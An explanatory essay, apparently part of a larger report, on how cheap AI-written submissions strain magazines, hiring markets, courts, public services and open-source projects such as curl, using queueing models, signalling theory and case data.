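The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld had this problem soon after ChatGPT's release. Its editor, Neil Clarke, told Marketplace that the magazine noticed about 50 apparently AI-written stories in December 2022 and twice as many in January. By 20 February 2023 it had received more than 500, and Clarke closed submissions that day. The magazine had also received 700 legitimate submissions by then, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023). Clarke expected the total to reach double the usual number by the end of the month, according to RallyPoint's partial repost of the NPR story.

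The magazine paid 12 cents a word, so a 5,000-word story would earn $600. A writer might spend weeks on one, but a chatbot could write one in minutes. Somebody who thought they had a 1% chance of acceptance would expect to earn $6 on average for very little work.

Machine-written stories probably had almost no chance of acceptance, since Clarke found them immediately obvious. Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions* reports that he blamed influencers who promoted AI as a way to get rich quickly. People decide whether to submit based on what they believe their chances are, so hopeless submissions can keep arriving if others tell people that submitting works.

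According to Willison (2023), other editors also told Clarke that magazines that paid well and were always open had a worse spam problem than those with lower pay or limited submission periods. That fits the model, although Clarke himself attributed it to websites promoting "write for money" schemes, which focused more on the magazines that were always open. AI was not the only cause of the spam. In a blog post reproduced in AI Incident Database's *A Concerning Trend* (2023), Clarke wrote that he had seen it increase since the early days of the pandemic.

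People caused this flood by submitting stories written by chatbots. An agent could also find the magazines, fill in their forms and send the stories. Clarke did not think any detection tool was reliable enough to sort the submissions, according to Fast Company (2023). But he could close the magazine to new stories because it had no duty to read them. A parking office usually has to keep accepting appeals, so extra appeals lengthen the queue.

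### Why delays grow so quickly near capacity

Suppose the parking office can decide an average of *m* appeals a day and receives an average of *a* a day, at random times. In a simple model with one clerk, an appeal takes an average of 1/(*m* − *a*) days from arrival to decision, as long as *a* is less than *m*. The table shows the results for an office that can decide 100 appeals a day.

| Appeals arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided appeals |
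|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | Keeps growing | Grows by 10 a day |

When appeals rise 19%, from 80 to 95 a day, the average time to a decision quadruples. At 99 a day, it is five times as long as at 95. At 110 a day, the office has 2,500 undecided appeals after 250 working days, and a new appeal waits 25 days for its turn.

The formula holds because, over a long period, the office goes from *n* undecided appeals to *n* + 1 as often as it goes from *n* + 1 back to *n*. If *P*ₙ is the share of time it has *n* undecided appeals, then *aP*ₙ = *mP*ₙ₊₁, so having one more is always *a*/*m* times as likely. The average number of undecided appeals is therefore *a*/(*m* − *a*), and dividing that by the *a* appeals that arrive each day gives the average time.

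Queues form even when an office receives fewer appeals than it can handle on average, because appeals arrive in clusters. A clerk can't use a quiet Monday to decide appeals that will arrive on Tuesday. When the average number of appeals is close to capacity, there are too few quiet periods to clear the backlog from busy ones.

Longer appeals can cause the same problem even if their number doesn't increase. If agents write appeals that take twice as long to read, the office can decide only 50 a day. With 80 arriving each day, the backlog grows by 30 a day.

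Small increases in the number and length of appeals also reinforce each other. Starting from 80 appeals a day, a 10% increase in number raises the average time from 0.05 to 0.08 days, and a 10% increase in reading time raises it to 0.09. Both increases together raise it to 0.34 days, nearly seven times the original.

Many public services have little room for such increases. Schmitz and colleagues say these services often run close to capacity because of tight budgets, inefficiency or legal duties to keep overheads low.

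The model is too simple to predict a real office's waiting times. It assumes that appeals arrive independently, but a company using agents might file thousands on the same day, which would cause longer delays. Offices also have several clerks, and much of the time a case takes may be spent waiting for someone else's documents. Clerks might read less carefully as the pile grows. Some drivers might give up, while others send reminders that create more work. The averages in the table also take time to reach. At 99 appeals a day, an office that started with no backlog would need more than a year to get close to the long-run average. But even under much broader assumptions, the same increase in work lengthens waits far more at an office that is already near capacity.

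### Effort as a filter and a signal

*Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) explains how a burden on applicants can be useful. It defines an ordeal as a burden people must accept to qualify for a benefit and that produces nothing of value. In its example, one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another 10. If applying takes away 11 units, the first person applies and still gains 89, while the second would lose 1 and doesn't apply. The programme reaches the person who gains more without investigating either of them, but that person loses 11 units by applying.

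If an agent reduces the burden of applying to 1 unit, both people apply. Eyal and Herlitz list long waits, travel and form-filling as typical ordeals. An agent can fill in forms and perhaps wait on hold, but it cannot sit in a waiting room for its user, so digital services are more exposed to this loss of screening than services that require people to turn up.

In that example, the two people face the same cost but gain different amounts. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers people who would gain the same amount but face different costs. An employer cannot see which workers are more able, but can see their education, which in Spence's example does not improve their performance. Less able workers produce 1 unit of value and more able workers produce 2. Reaching education level *y* costs a less able worker *y* and a more able worker *y*/2, because more able workers find studying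 easier.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with an education level of at least 1.5 and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who reached that level would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they do better to skip the education and earn 1. A more able worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they get the education. Education then accurately signals ability. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would have the same effect.

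Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) argue in *Undermining Mental Proof* that AI's effect on a signal depends on whose costs it reduces. If AI lets the less able send the signal at the same cost as the more able, the signal no longer distinguishes them. If AI halves everyone's costs, the two groups' costs still differ. But in Spence's example, a less able worker could then reach a level of 1.5 at a cost of 0.75 and keep 1.25, so both groups would do it. The employer would have to raise the threshold to between 2 and 4, or offer a smaller reward for reaching it.

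Employers have a harder time raising the threshold for cover letters, because once every letter addresses every point in the job advertisement, they can't ask for much more tailoring.

### What happened to cover letters on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a cover letter. An employer may receive around 60 applications within minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. On 19 April 2023, the site introduced a tool that reads the job post and writes a tailored letter with one click. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers could not see which applicants had used it.

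Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by comparing the words in each letter with those in the job post, giving more weight to unusual words. To estimate the tool's effect, they compared changes among 3,853 freelancers with access to it and 14,395 without. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched, so they had to assume that GPT-4's effects had already stabilised.

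Access to the tool clearly made letters more tailored, especially among freelancers who had previously written generic ones. Most users put little work into the result. They submitted more than 75% of the tool's letters within a minute of clicking the button.

It is less clear whether the tool helped people get work. Access raised the chance of a callback, a private chat that an employer starts with a bidder, by 0.38 percentage points, or 5.2% of the earlier rate. For bids that used the tool, the estimated gain was 3.22 points, or 44%. Cui and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive, because the effect of access could disappear if callback rates in the two groups had already been trending slightly differently.

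The change in how employers treated tailored letters is much clearer. Before the tool was introduced, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored had about a 0.49 percentage point higher chance of a callback. Afterwards, that advantage fell by 52%, to about 0.24 points, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened by 36% among letters that freelancers wrote without the tool. Some of these freelancers may have used ChatGPT, which the researchers could not observe, but employers probably also became more sceptical of polished letters in general. Employers who had hired on the site before the tool's launch reacted more strongly than those who hadn't. These results come from comparing the whole market before and after the launch, so other changes in the spring of 2023 may have contributed.

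Employers relied more on freelancers' reputation scores, which the site calculates from past reviews. The link between reputation and callbacks became 22% stronger. Wages and the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work did not noticeably change, so employers seem to have found another way to choose freelancers.

Employers may still have chosen worse freelancers. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on the same site. Before language models became common, a letter that was one standard deviation more customised helped a freelancer as much as lowering their bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. In the paper's model, reputation and other visible characteristics explain only an estimated 3% of the differences in freelancers' ability, which would make reputation a poor replacement for the letter.

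Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which cover letters carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able freelancers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when employers had little besides price to judge by.

In the simulation, the signal disappears completely, but Cui and colleagues found that about half of its link to callbacks remained after the first few months. The steady rate of completed jobs also suggests that the harm was smaller than in the simulation, though completed work can still be mediocre.

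Freelancer.com also limited bids to 6 a month on a free account and 100 on the cheapest plan that included the tool. Cui and colleagues suggest that these limits may explain why they saw no large increase in applications. By contrast, they note that LinkedIn, a much larger job site, reported 45% more applications in 2025 than a year earlier.

### How far the problem extends

Many other institutions have relied on the effort of writing to limit how much they receive. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan lists 50 kinds of submission or message that AI has made easier to produce, including patent applications, grant proposals, insurance claims, dating messages and tips for journalists.

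The evidence for these examples varies in quality, and Narayanan grades each source with one to three stars and marks doubtful claims with a warning sign. He considers the study by Cui and colleagues the best evidence in the collection that effort no longer works as a filter. His entry reports a 51% increase in callbacks, a figure from an earlier version of the study. The comparable figure in the November 2026 version is the 44% for bids that used the tool.

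His first entry, on personalised cold emails, shows how uneven the evidence can be. One three-star source reports that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025, but senders may have changed how they write spam without sending more of it. Another reports that AI cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds, but the figure comes from only one company. A third gives striking costs and response rates that Narayanan could not trace to any original data. The list makes a good case that many institutions could have the same problem as Clarkesworld, but it cannot show how many do, because it is a collection of examples that fit the argument.

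### When friction keeps out the wrong people

But the old barriers often kept out people with good cases. Paperwork is hardest for a driver who works two jobs, reads poorly or is ill, none of which makes the driver's case weaker. Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves say that restrictions work only if they are substantially harder on impostors than on the intended recipients. A complicated form may be easier for impostors, because someone who files many dubious claims learns what to write. Researchers call such obstacles "administrative burden", and many want governments to reduce them.

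The Medicare Advantage figures support this objection, since patients and clinics challenged few refusals even though most appeals succeeded.

Evidence from an Indonesian cash programme is more mixed. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* reports on a field experiment there and concludes that an ordeal, such as a wait to apply, can lead the right people to select themselves. But making an existing ordeal somewhat harder can burden applicants more without improving the selection. In the paper's model, waiting times would have to triple, to nine hours or more, to have a detectable further effect. A small amount of friction may therefore be enough for most of the useful screening.

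Signals can be wasteful too. If half the workers in Spence's example are more able and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average value of 1.5. With the education threshold at 1.5, less able workers earn 1 and more able workers keep 1.25 after paying for their education. Both groups would be better off without the signal. This result assumes that workers produce the same amount whether or not the employer can tell them apart. In a real company, knowing who is more able helps managers put people in the right jobs.

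Removing friction can also harm the people it was meant to help, depending on what institutions replace it with. Cui and colleagues warn that relying on reputation favours established freelancers over newcomers, who have no reviews yet. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect people outside trusted networks to be hurt most when effort no longer works as a signal. An unknown applicant could once show their interest by writing an unusually thoughtful letter. If employers stop believing such letters, the applicant may need a recommendation from someone the employer already knows.

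Making submissions easier to write therefore does the most harm where the effort gave reliable information about something the institution could not check another way. Galdin and Silbert estimate a correlation of 0.55 between how customised a freelancer's letter is and the freelancer's ability, so employers on Freelancer.com had useful information to lose. A parking office needs such clues less, because good writing in an appeal is weak evidence that the sign had fallen down, and the clerk can look at the photograph instead. The office's main problem is finding time to look at all the photographs.

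## Government services and courts: what 84 cases show

Like the parking office, many public bodies report receiving more requests, or longer ones, than their staff have time to read. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 such cases. Court records from Germany and the United States help test how far AI was responsible.

### How the researchers chose the cases

The researchers searched the same 13 areas of government in 12 countries, including Brazil, Estonia, Japan and the United States. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might have a problem. Models then investigated nearly all of them, and one researcher checked each recommendation to keep or drop a case.

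Each case had to meet three conditions. For example, a surge in appeals at a parking office would count only if drivers had a plausible way to use AI, such as having it write the appeal. Official statements or another good source would also have to describe the surge, and the city or a reputable outsider, such as an established newspaper, would have to publicly attribute it to AI. Fewer than 4% of candidates met all three conditions, and the third ruled out the most.

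The 84 cases come from 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 cases (69%), and only outsiders did so in the other 26. Courts and legal services account for 19 cases, complaints to regulators for 10 and benefits for 9. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases (90%) and more numerous in 50 (60%). Both changes occurred in 42 cases, and in eight cases requests became more numerous but not longer or more complex.

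In 87% of cases, a language model wrote the text and a person did the rest. The researchers found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. They count ordinary chatbots with web search as agents, so "agentic" describes the risk better than most of the cases. They may also have missed some agents, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a letter but can't tell whether a person or an agent ticked the boxes on a form.

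Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many officials and outsiders to make the same mistake independently. But their judgements may not be independent, because officials in different countries read similar news about AI, and an agency that wants more staff or higher fees has a reason to blame AI. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of those start rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers accept that their method can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused.

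### What AI takes off the applicant's hands

The administrative burden of dealing with government includes learning, compliance and psychological costs. The table shows what each cost might mean for a German woman whose job centre has cut her unemployment benefit, and which of the abilities listed by Schmitz and colleagues could reduce it.

| Cost | What the woman has to do | What an agent could do |
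|---|---|---|
| Learning | Find out whether the cut was lawful and how to challenge it | Explain the rules in plain language and compare them with her circumstances |
| Compliance | Write the challenge, gather documents, get through the website and meet the deadline | Draft the text, attach the files, operate the browser and track the date |
| Psychological | Explain her case again to each official and wait without news | Remember the case history, check on progress and make follow-up calls |

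The chatbots in most of the 84 cases make it easier to learn how a service works and to do the writing, which is a large part of meeting its requirements. Users still have to send the letter and chase the reply. An agent that also did these tasks could help people who are still deterred by them, so demand could rise much further.

Some benefit budgets are large enough only because not everyone who is eligible claims. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so it would need more money if AI helped every eligible person claim. The extra spending would strain the budget, but benefits would also reach the people they are meant for.

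### Applying the risk matrix

Schmitz and colleagues also present a risk matrix of 13 factors that may make flooding more likely or more harmful. They expect the highest near-term risk at services where success is worth a lot of money and difficult paperwork has kept demand down, such as courts and tax offices.

Germany's social courts, one of the 84 cases, hear disputes over matters such as unemployment benefit and health insurance. People can file without a lawyer, and many have trouble finding one. Germany has 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law, according to a parliamentary question in *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). The judges' association NRV (2026) points out that judges also have a duty to examine AI-written submissions carefully.

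The table applies the matrix to these courts. The ratings are a rough judgement.

| Factors | Situation at the social courts | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do, and who can use it (1–2) | Free chatbots can write a legal filing | High |
| How easy the service is to reach (3) | The courts accept free text, and claimants need no lawyer | High |
| Effort that used to deter people (4) | Social law is complicated and specialist lawyers are scarce | High |
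| Value of success (5) | A win can restore the money someone lives on | High |
| Ability to absorb a surge (6–9) | Judges must read free text, but their backlog had been shrinking | Medium |
| Legal limits on the response (10–11) | Judges must examine every filing, however long | High |
| Slack in budgets (12–13) | Successful claims can add to benefit spending | Medium |

This good fit doesn't show that the matrix can predict flooding, because the researchers built it partly from cases like this one. A better test would be to rate services now and see which have a surge over the next few years.

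### German social courts

Suits at the 68 social courts rose by 10% in 2025, to more than 263,500, and urgent cases rose by 47%, to almost 40,000, according to WNOZ's *KI erleichtert Rechtsweg und erhöht Zahl der Sozialklagen*. In an urgent case, a claimant asks for a quick provisional ruling because the main case would take too long. Together, suits and urgent cases rose by about 14%, so the 55% that Schmitz and colleagues cite for some courts is far from typical.

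The growth continued in 2026. In Lower Saxony, urgent applications more than doubled in the first half of the year, from 1,495 to 3,083, and suits rose by 21% (Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026)). Bavaria's urgent cases also more than doubled in the third quarter, according to Sonntagsblatt's *Landessozialgerichts-Präsidentin kritisiert Klageflut aufgrund von KI* (2026).

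Social courts in North Rhine-Westphalia received 77,580 suits in 2017, 60,671 in 2024 and 66,308 in 2025 (Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026)). The 2025 figure was still 15% below that of 2017. Urgent applications had also been falling, from 8,569 in 2016 to 4,888 in 2024 (Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Anträge auf einstweiligen Rechtsschutz vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026)). But UA.News' *Germany’s social courts see surge in filings, some linked to AI* (2026) reports about 3,600 in the first quarter of 2026 alone. That is about two-thirds more than in an average quarter of 2016, the busiest year between 2014 and 2024. The rise in suits may partly be a recovery from a low point, but the surge in urgent applications is new.

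Judges attribute the surge to AI mostly because of the filings themselves. Lioba Huss, vice-president of the higher social court for Lower Saxony and Bremen, says AI-written filings are often long, contain general legal remarks barely related to the case, and cite rulings that are irrelevant or don't exist. The filings aren't labeled, so the judges' estimates rest on experience and vary by field of law, according to Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026). In May 2026 the federal government told parliament that it had no reliable figures showing an increase in AI-written filings.

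Even if AI wrote a filing, the claimant might have gone to court without it. Markus Hau, a judge in Berlin-Brandenburg, names both AI and tougher penalties for unemployed people as causes of a 28% rise in cases there. The penalties could explain some of the 55% rise in Bavaria's cases about basic benefits for jobseekers, but not the 37% rise in its health insurance cases, which higher insurance contributions might explain. AI could have contributed to both increases in Bavaria, and Huss says it often advises people to go to court.

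Longer filings add to judges' work. One application ran to 4,500 pages, according to *Bürgergeld-Klagewelle durch KI*. At two minutes a page, a judge would need 150 hours to read it, or nearly four working weeks.

Urgent cases also delay the others. Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, says they keep judges from claimants' serious cases (Bindra, in *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe*). In 2024 North Rhine-Westphalia's courts closed 5,358 more suits than they received, but in 2025 they received 3,553 more than they closed. The increase in new suits accounts for nearly two-thirds of that reversal. The rest came from the courts closing fewer suits, as you would expect if urgent cases were taking up judges' time.

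At the court in Duisburg, however, the average case took 13.65 months in 2025, down from 14.8, and the backlog grew by only 4.4% (Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026)). The courts may have been coping better than the complaints suggest. But if the average covers only finished cases, as is usual, it can fall even as harder cases remain unresolved.

### Americans who sue without a lawyer

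*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) is a study of people who represent themselves in US federal courts. It uses records of more than 4.5 million civil cases since 2005, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass lawsuits such as those over a recalled product. To look for AI text, Shah and Levy ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on 200 random complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) from each year between 2019 and 2026.

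| Year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases | Complaints with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 average | 23,210 | About 11% | 0.1% (2019–2022) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |

The case figures are for fiscal years, which start in October, and the text samples are for calendar years. The 2025 total was 79% above the earlier average. By May, courts had received another 29,323 cases in fiscal 2026 (eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026)). Cases with lawyers did not decline, so most of the extra cases were probably additional lawsuits rather than existing ones in which AI had replaced a lawyer. In early 2026, the detector flagged 18% of complaints.

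Shah and Levy say they cannot prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to it at the same time, so there is no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they still overstate AI's role, because filings began rising in 2021 and household debt was growing. Self-represented filings also rose around the Great Recession, long before chatbots, by 42% between 2008 and 2012 according to Georgetown Law, and by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013 according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both are well below 79%.

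AI probably doesn't explain most of the first increase in filings. In 2023, filings were already 18% above the earlier average, but the detector found AI text in only 1% of complaints. AI could also have helped people in ways that left no trace in the text.

Debt is a weaker explanation for the later rise. Georgetown Law argues that people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. Those people would be defendants, but the number of self-represented defendants fell from an average of 4,650 a year before AI to 3,896 in 2025. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, whose number roughly doubled from 19,705 to 39,167. Financial trouble can still lead people to sue, for example over a lost job.

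Georgetown Law also suggests that people are suing on their own because the Trump administration cut back federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law. The cutbacks may have added to the 2025 jump, but they can't explain the 2024 one, since that fiscal year ended before the administration took office.

Shah and Levy found that self-representation grew mainly in types of case where it was already common, such as civil rights, and barely grew in those where it was rare, such as patents. They expected this pattern because AI helps most where good paperwork is a large part of the job. But Georgetown Law points out that people with patents or large shareholdings also tend to be richer, so financial hardship could produce the same pattern. In all but six states, the 2025 total was higher than in every year before AI. This rules out a purely local cause, but the national economy could still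 be responsible.

The text samples are harder to explain without AI. Georgetown Law warns that detectors can wrongly flag non-native English speakers, and that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy did not cover legal text. But false alarms seem rare in legal complaints, since the detector flagged only one of the 800 in Shah and Levy's sample from before 2023. The sample's main weakness is that it mixes lawyers' complaints with those of self-represented people. If AI caused all 18,280 cases above the earlier average in 2025, it must have helped with at least 44% of self-represented cases that year. A sample of only self-represented people's complaints would show whether that is plausible.

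*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal filings and found a similar rise in the share of self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.33% to 16.94%. The rise remained after adjustment for earlier trends and other characteristics of the filings. AI therefore probably accounts for much of the growth since 2024, though neither study can measure how much.

The courts have more work as a result. Shah and Levy compared only cases they could follow for at least 180 days. Otherwise recent cases would look faster than they are, because the slow ones haven't finished yet. Self-represented cases took about as long as before, but the number of entries on a case's official record in its first 180 days, such as motions and orders, rose from 16.9 to 23.3. In cases with lawyers, it rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Because there were also more self-represented cases, the average court had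 158% more entries from them by the spring of 2025.

### Freedom of information and complaints

The evidence is thinner for Australia's freedom-of-information requests, which let people ask government bodies for their documents. Schmitz and colleagues include this case because the government cited a wave of AI-generated requests when it considered bringing back fees. They classify it as a rise in the number of requests, not their length. Even a one-line request can create work, since staff may have to search thousands of emails and check each for private details.

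The government's statement is weaker evidence than a judge's description of filings, because the government was defending an unpopular plan that opposition politicians called undemocratic. A rise in requests could also come from a political controversy, or from more people asking for their own immigration or medical files. The government could test the claim by publishing the number of each kind of request and a sample of their texts, with names removed.

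Complaints to regulators can be just as hard to interpret. England's Housing Ombudsman, which handles disputes between tenants and social landlords, has received many more complaints in recent years. In October 2022 a change in the law let tenants complain to it without first going through a politician or waiting eight weeks. In November a coroner ruled that mould in a rented flat had killed a two-year-old boy, Awaab Ishak, and the case received wide news coverage. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Total complaints cannot show how much each of these contributed to the rise. If the ruling mattered most, complaints about damp and mould should have grown much faster than those about service charges, whereas AI should have made both easier to write.

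Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have also grown, and AI is not the only possible cause. Rising debt gives people more to dispute with their lenders. Companies that file claims for customers were using templates to send them in bulk long before language models, and could do the same with complaints. Changes at the bureau may also have affected the figures. According to Georgetown Law, the administration had "gutted" the bureau's complaint programme by October 2025.

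### What entitled claimants gain

More filings also mean that more people are pursuing their rights. In the American results, the new cases seem to be about as strong as the old ones, at least among those that end quickly. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 20% to 23% and dismissals by a judge from 60% to 63%. Other losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. If cheap AI help had brought in mainly hopeless cases, the success rate should have fallen, as it does in the simple model of the parking office.

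Settlements more than doubled, from about 390 to over 900 per quarter. Dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500, or roughly two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. Whether the extra settlements justify the extra dismissals depends partly on what the settlements were worth, which the court records don't show. Some defendants may have paid just to avoid answering a stream of AI-written motions.

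Immigration cases in Vermont show more clearly how AI can help. Some immigrants had waited two years or more for a decision on a routine application, and a federal court can order the agency to decide. Online communities shared instructions for filing such cases in Vermont, which has a small, fast court. One widely shared guide recommended drafting the request with Microsoft's free Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it. The people filing had real applications and real delays, but the court's self-represented cases rose about 25-fold, from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024.

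German claimants may have gained too. In Saxony, claimants won at least part of what they asked for in 24% of urgent rulings in 2025, compared with 27% in 2021, 37% in 2022 and 26% in 2024 (Medienservice Sachsen). About 58% of urgent cases ended in a ruling. If the same rates applied to the 1,588 additional urgent applications in Lower Saxony, around 225 more people would have won something in half a year, and even a partial win can matter a great deal to someone who cannot pay the rent. This estimate is rough because the two states may differ and the additional applications may be weaker.

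Judges who complain about AI filings accept some of this. Huss welcomes easier access to the courts in principle, and Julia Pfeffer, a judge in Hesse, acknowledges that AI often makes it easier for people to pursue their rights. VdK, an association that represents people on benefits, says claimants want guidance in a complicated system and do not want to paralyse the courts. Many have no lawyer to turn to and may get no help without a chatbot.

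However, much of the burden falls on other claimants. A woman with a strong case about her pension may wait longer because judges must first deal with urgent applications that a chatbot wrongly encouraged. Shorter filings would reduce these delays without keeping anyone out of court. Edith Mente, president of Bavaria's higher social court, advises claimants to state only what they want and which points the authority overlooked, because the legal assessment is the court's job. A chatbot can write that in half a page if the claimant asks.

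## Open-source projects and scientific publishing

Many of the people who check open-source code and scientific papers do it for free. Anyone may read and reuse open-source code and propose changes to it. The project's maintainers, often volunteers, decide which changes to accept. Journals and conferences ask researchers in the same field to judge each paper, a process called peer review, and rarely pay them.

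Open-source projects and scientific publishers both accept work from strangers, and rejecting a plausible submission takes expertise. A parking clerk can check a claim about a fallen sign by glancing at a photograph. But a maintainer who receives a report of a security flaw has to work out whether the code behaves as described, and a reviewer has to find the step where an experiment or proof goes wrong.

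### What one security report costs

One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It has an estimated 30 billion installations, on devices including phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on the project's security reports for years.

Suppose somebody reports that curl uses memory it has already released when a server interrupts an upload. A member of the security team replies, usually within an hour. The team reads the code and the rules of the protocol, tries to reproduce the fault, and questions the reporter. If the fault is real, the team agrees on its severity, writes a patch, identifies which release introduced the fault, and writes a public notice for users.

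In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and earlier posts, Stenberg estimates that a report takes three or four of the team's seven members between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some members may have only three hours a week for curl, so one report can take all the time a volunteer has that week. Obvious nonsense takes a few minutes. The reports that take longest are long, well written and wrong, because the team has to follow the argument to the point where it fails.

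Pull requests have caused curl less trouble. About 200 automated jobs check each one, and nobody needs to read it until it passes. But passing tests does not show that a project wants a change or can maintain it, so a person still has to decide whether to accept it.

### How curl's bug bounty ended

In April 2019, curl began paying for reports of vulnerabilities, from roughly $500 for a minor one to almost $5,000 for a serious one. The scheme worked well for five years. In 2025 the share of reports that the team confirmed fell below 5%, so the team had to read more than 20 reports to find one vulnerability, up from six or seven. By July, about a fifth of the year's submissions were what Stenberg calls AI slop, meaning reports that a chatbot had plainly made up. Many others were poor, and he suspected that AI had misled the people who sent them too. The share may also have fallen because researchers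 had already found the easiest flaws.

The reward encouraged people to send in reports in the hope of being paid, as Clarkesworld's payments had done with stories. Stenberg first tried milder deterrents, according to LWN, a news site for open-source developers. He asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. On 31 January 2026 curl ended the bounty, which had paid out over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities.

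Junk reports then largely disappeared, but the total kept rising. The table combines Stenberg's figures from that post with those in his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), *The pressure* (2026) and *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Period | Reports | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 in total | 15.4% | 19.4% |
| 2025 | About two a week in the first half, more later | Under 5% | Not given |
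| 2026, after the bounty | About double the 2025 rate; more than one a day by May | 15–16% in April | About 43% |

If April's rate was typical of 2026, nearly 60% of reports now point to a real problem, up from about 35% before AI reports became common. Judging by their wording and length, almost all reports involve AI, so the recovery did not come from people going back to writing reports themselves.

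Better models are probably the main reason. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who only wanted money, but in an informal poll, maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same change. It is unlikely that all these projects had just stopped paying for reports. Rewards do not fully explain the earlier flood either, since other open-source projects that paid them, such as Ruby and Node, saw no meaningful increase in the year before curl's bounty ended. Some projects still receive junk. According to ITPro, Google paused its open-source bounty because of automated submissions, most of them invalid.

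### Good reports that nobody has time for

Better reports brought curl's team more work, because it has to fix the flaws that turn out to be real. In May 2026, reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024. Seven a week would take the team about 10 to 84 hours, based on Stenberg's earlier estimate of the time per report. He was spending almost all his days on the reports, and his wife raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

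Stenberg's team stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he recalls that maintainers felt relief within days and returned to features they had neglected. He received only one report, by email, and ignored it. He knew of no harm to users, though he could not yet rule it out.

The pause was still risky. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's new scanning service, reported a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the report had arrived in early July, it would have waited until August unless somebody made an exception.

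From 26 October, curl asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them, and to keep only more serious ones private. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly more time to study each flaw before it is fixed. Stenberg accepts this risk because over 90% of submissions fall below the serious level and the maintainers can't keep up alone.

In November, after curl had joined Anthropic's scanning service, the company sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Curl's maintainers, who had recently raised their bar for calling something a vulnerability, confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one report proposed a change that would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the reports identified real bugs, but most of those bugs were less serious than claimed.

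By then, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the bounty produced in nearly seven years. Most flaws in curl are minor, and Stenberg says many of the new reports rely on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. But attackers have the same AI tools, so the team cannot ignore the flaws those tools find. Most of the burden falls on the maintainers, though curl's users benefit from the repairs. Paying customers kept their support during the July pause, but no new company bought a support contract, and Stenberg concluded that curl's commercial users were not worried.

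### Caps on contributions to other projects

GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, has given maintainers more ways to limit contributions. Since February 2026, they can turn pull requests off or accept them only from approved collaborators, as GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) explains. In June, GitHub added a less drastic option that lets maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a project at once.

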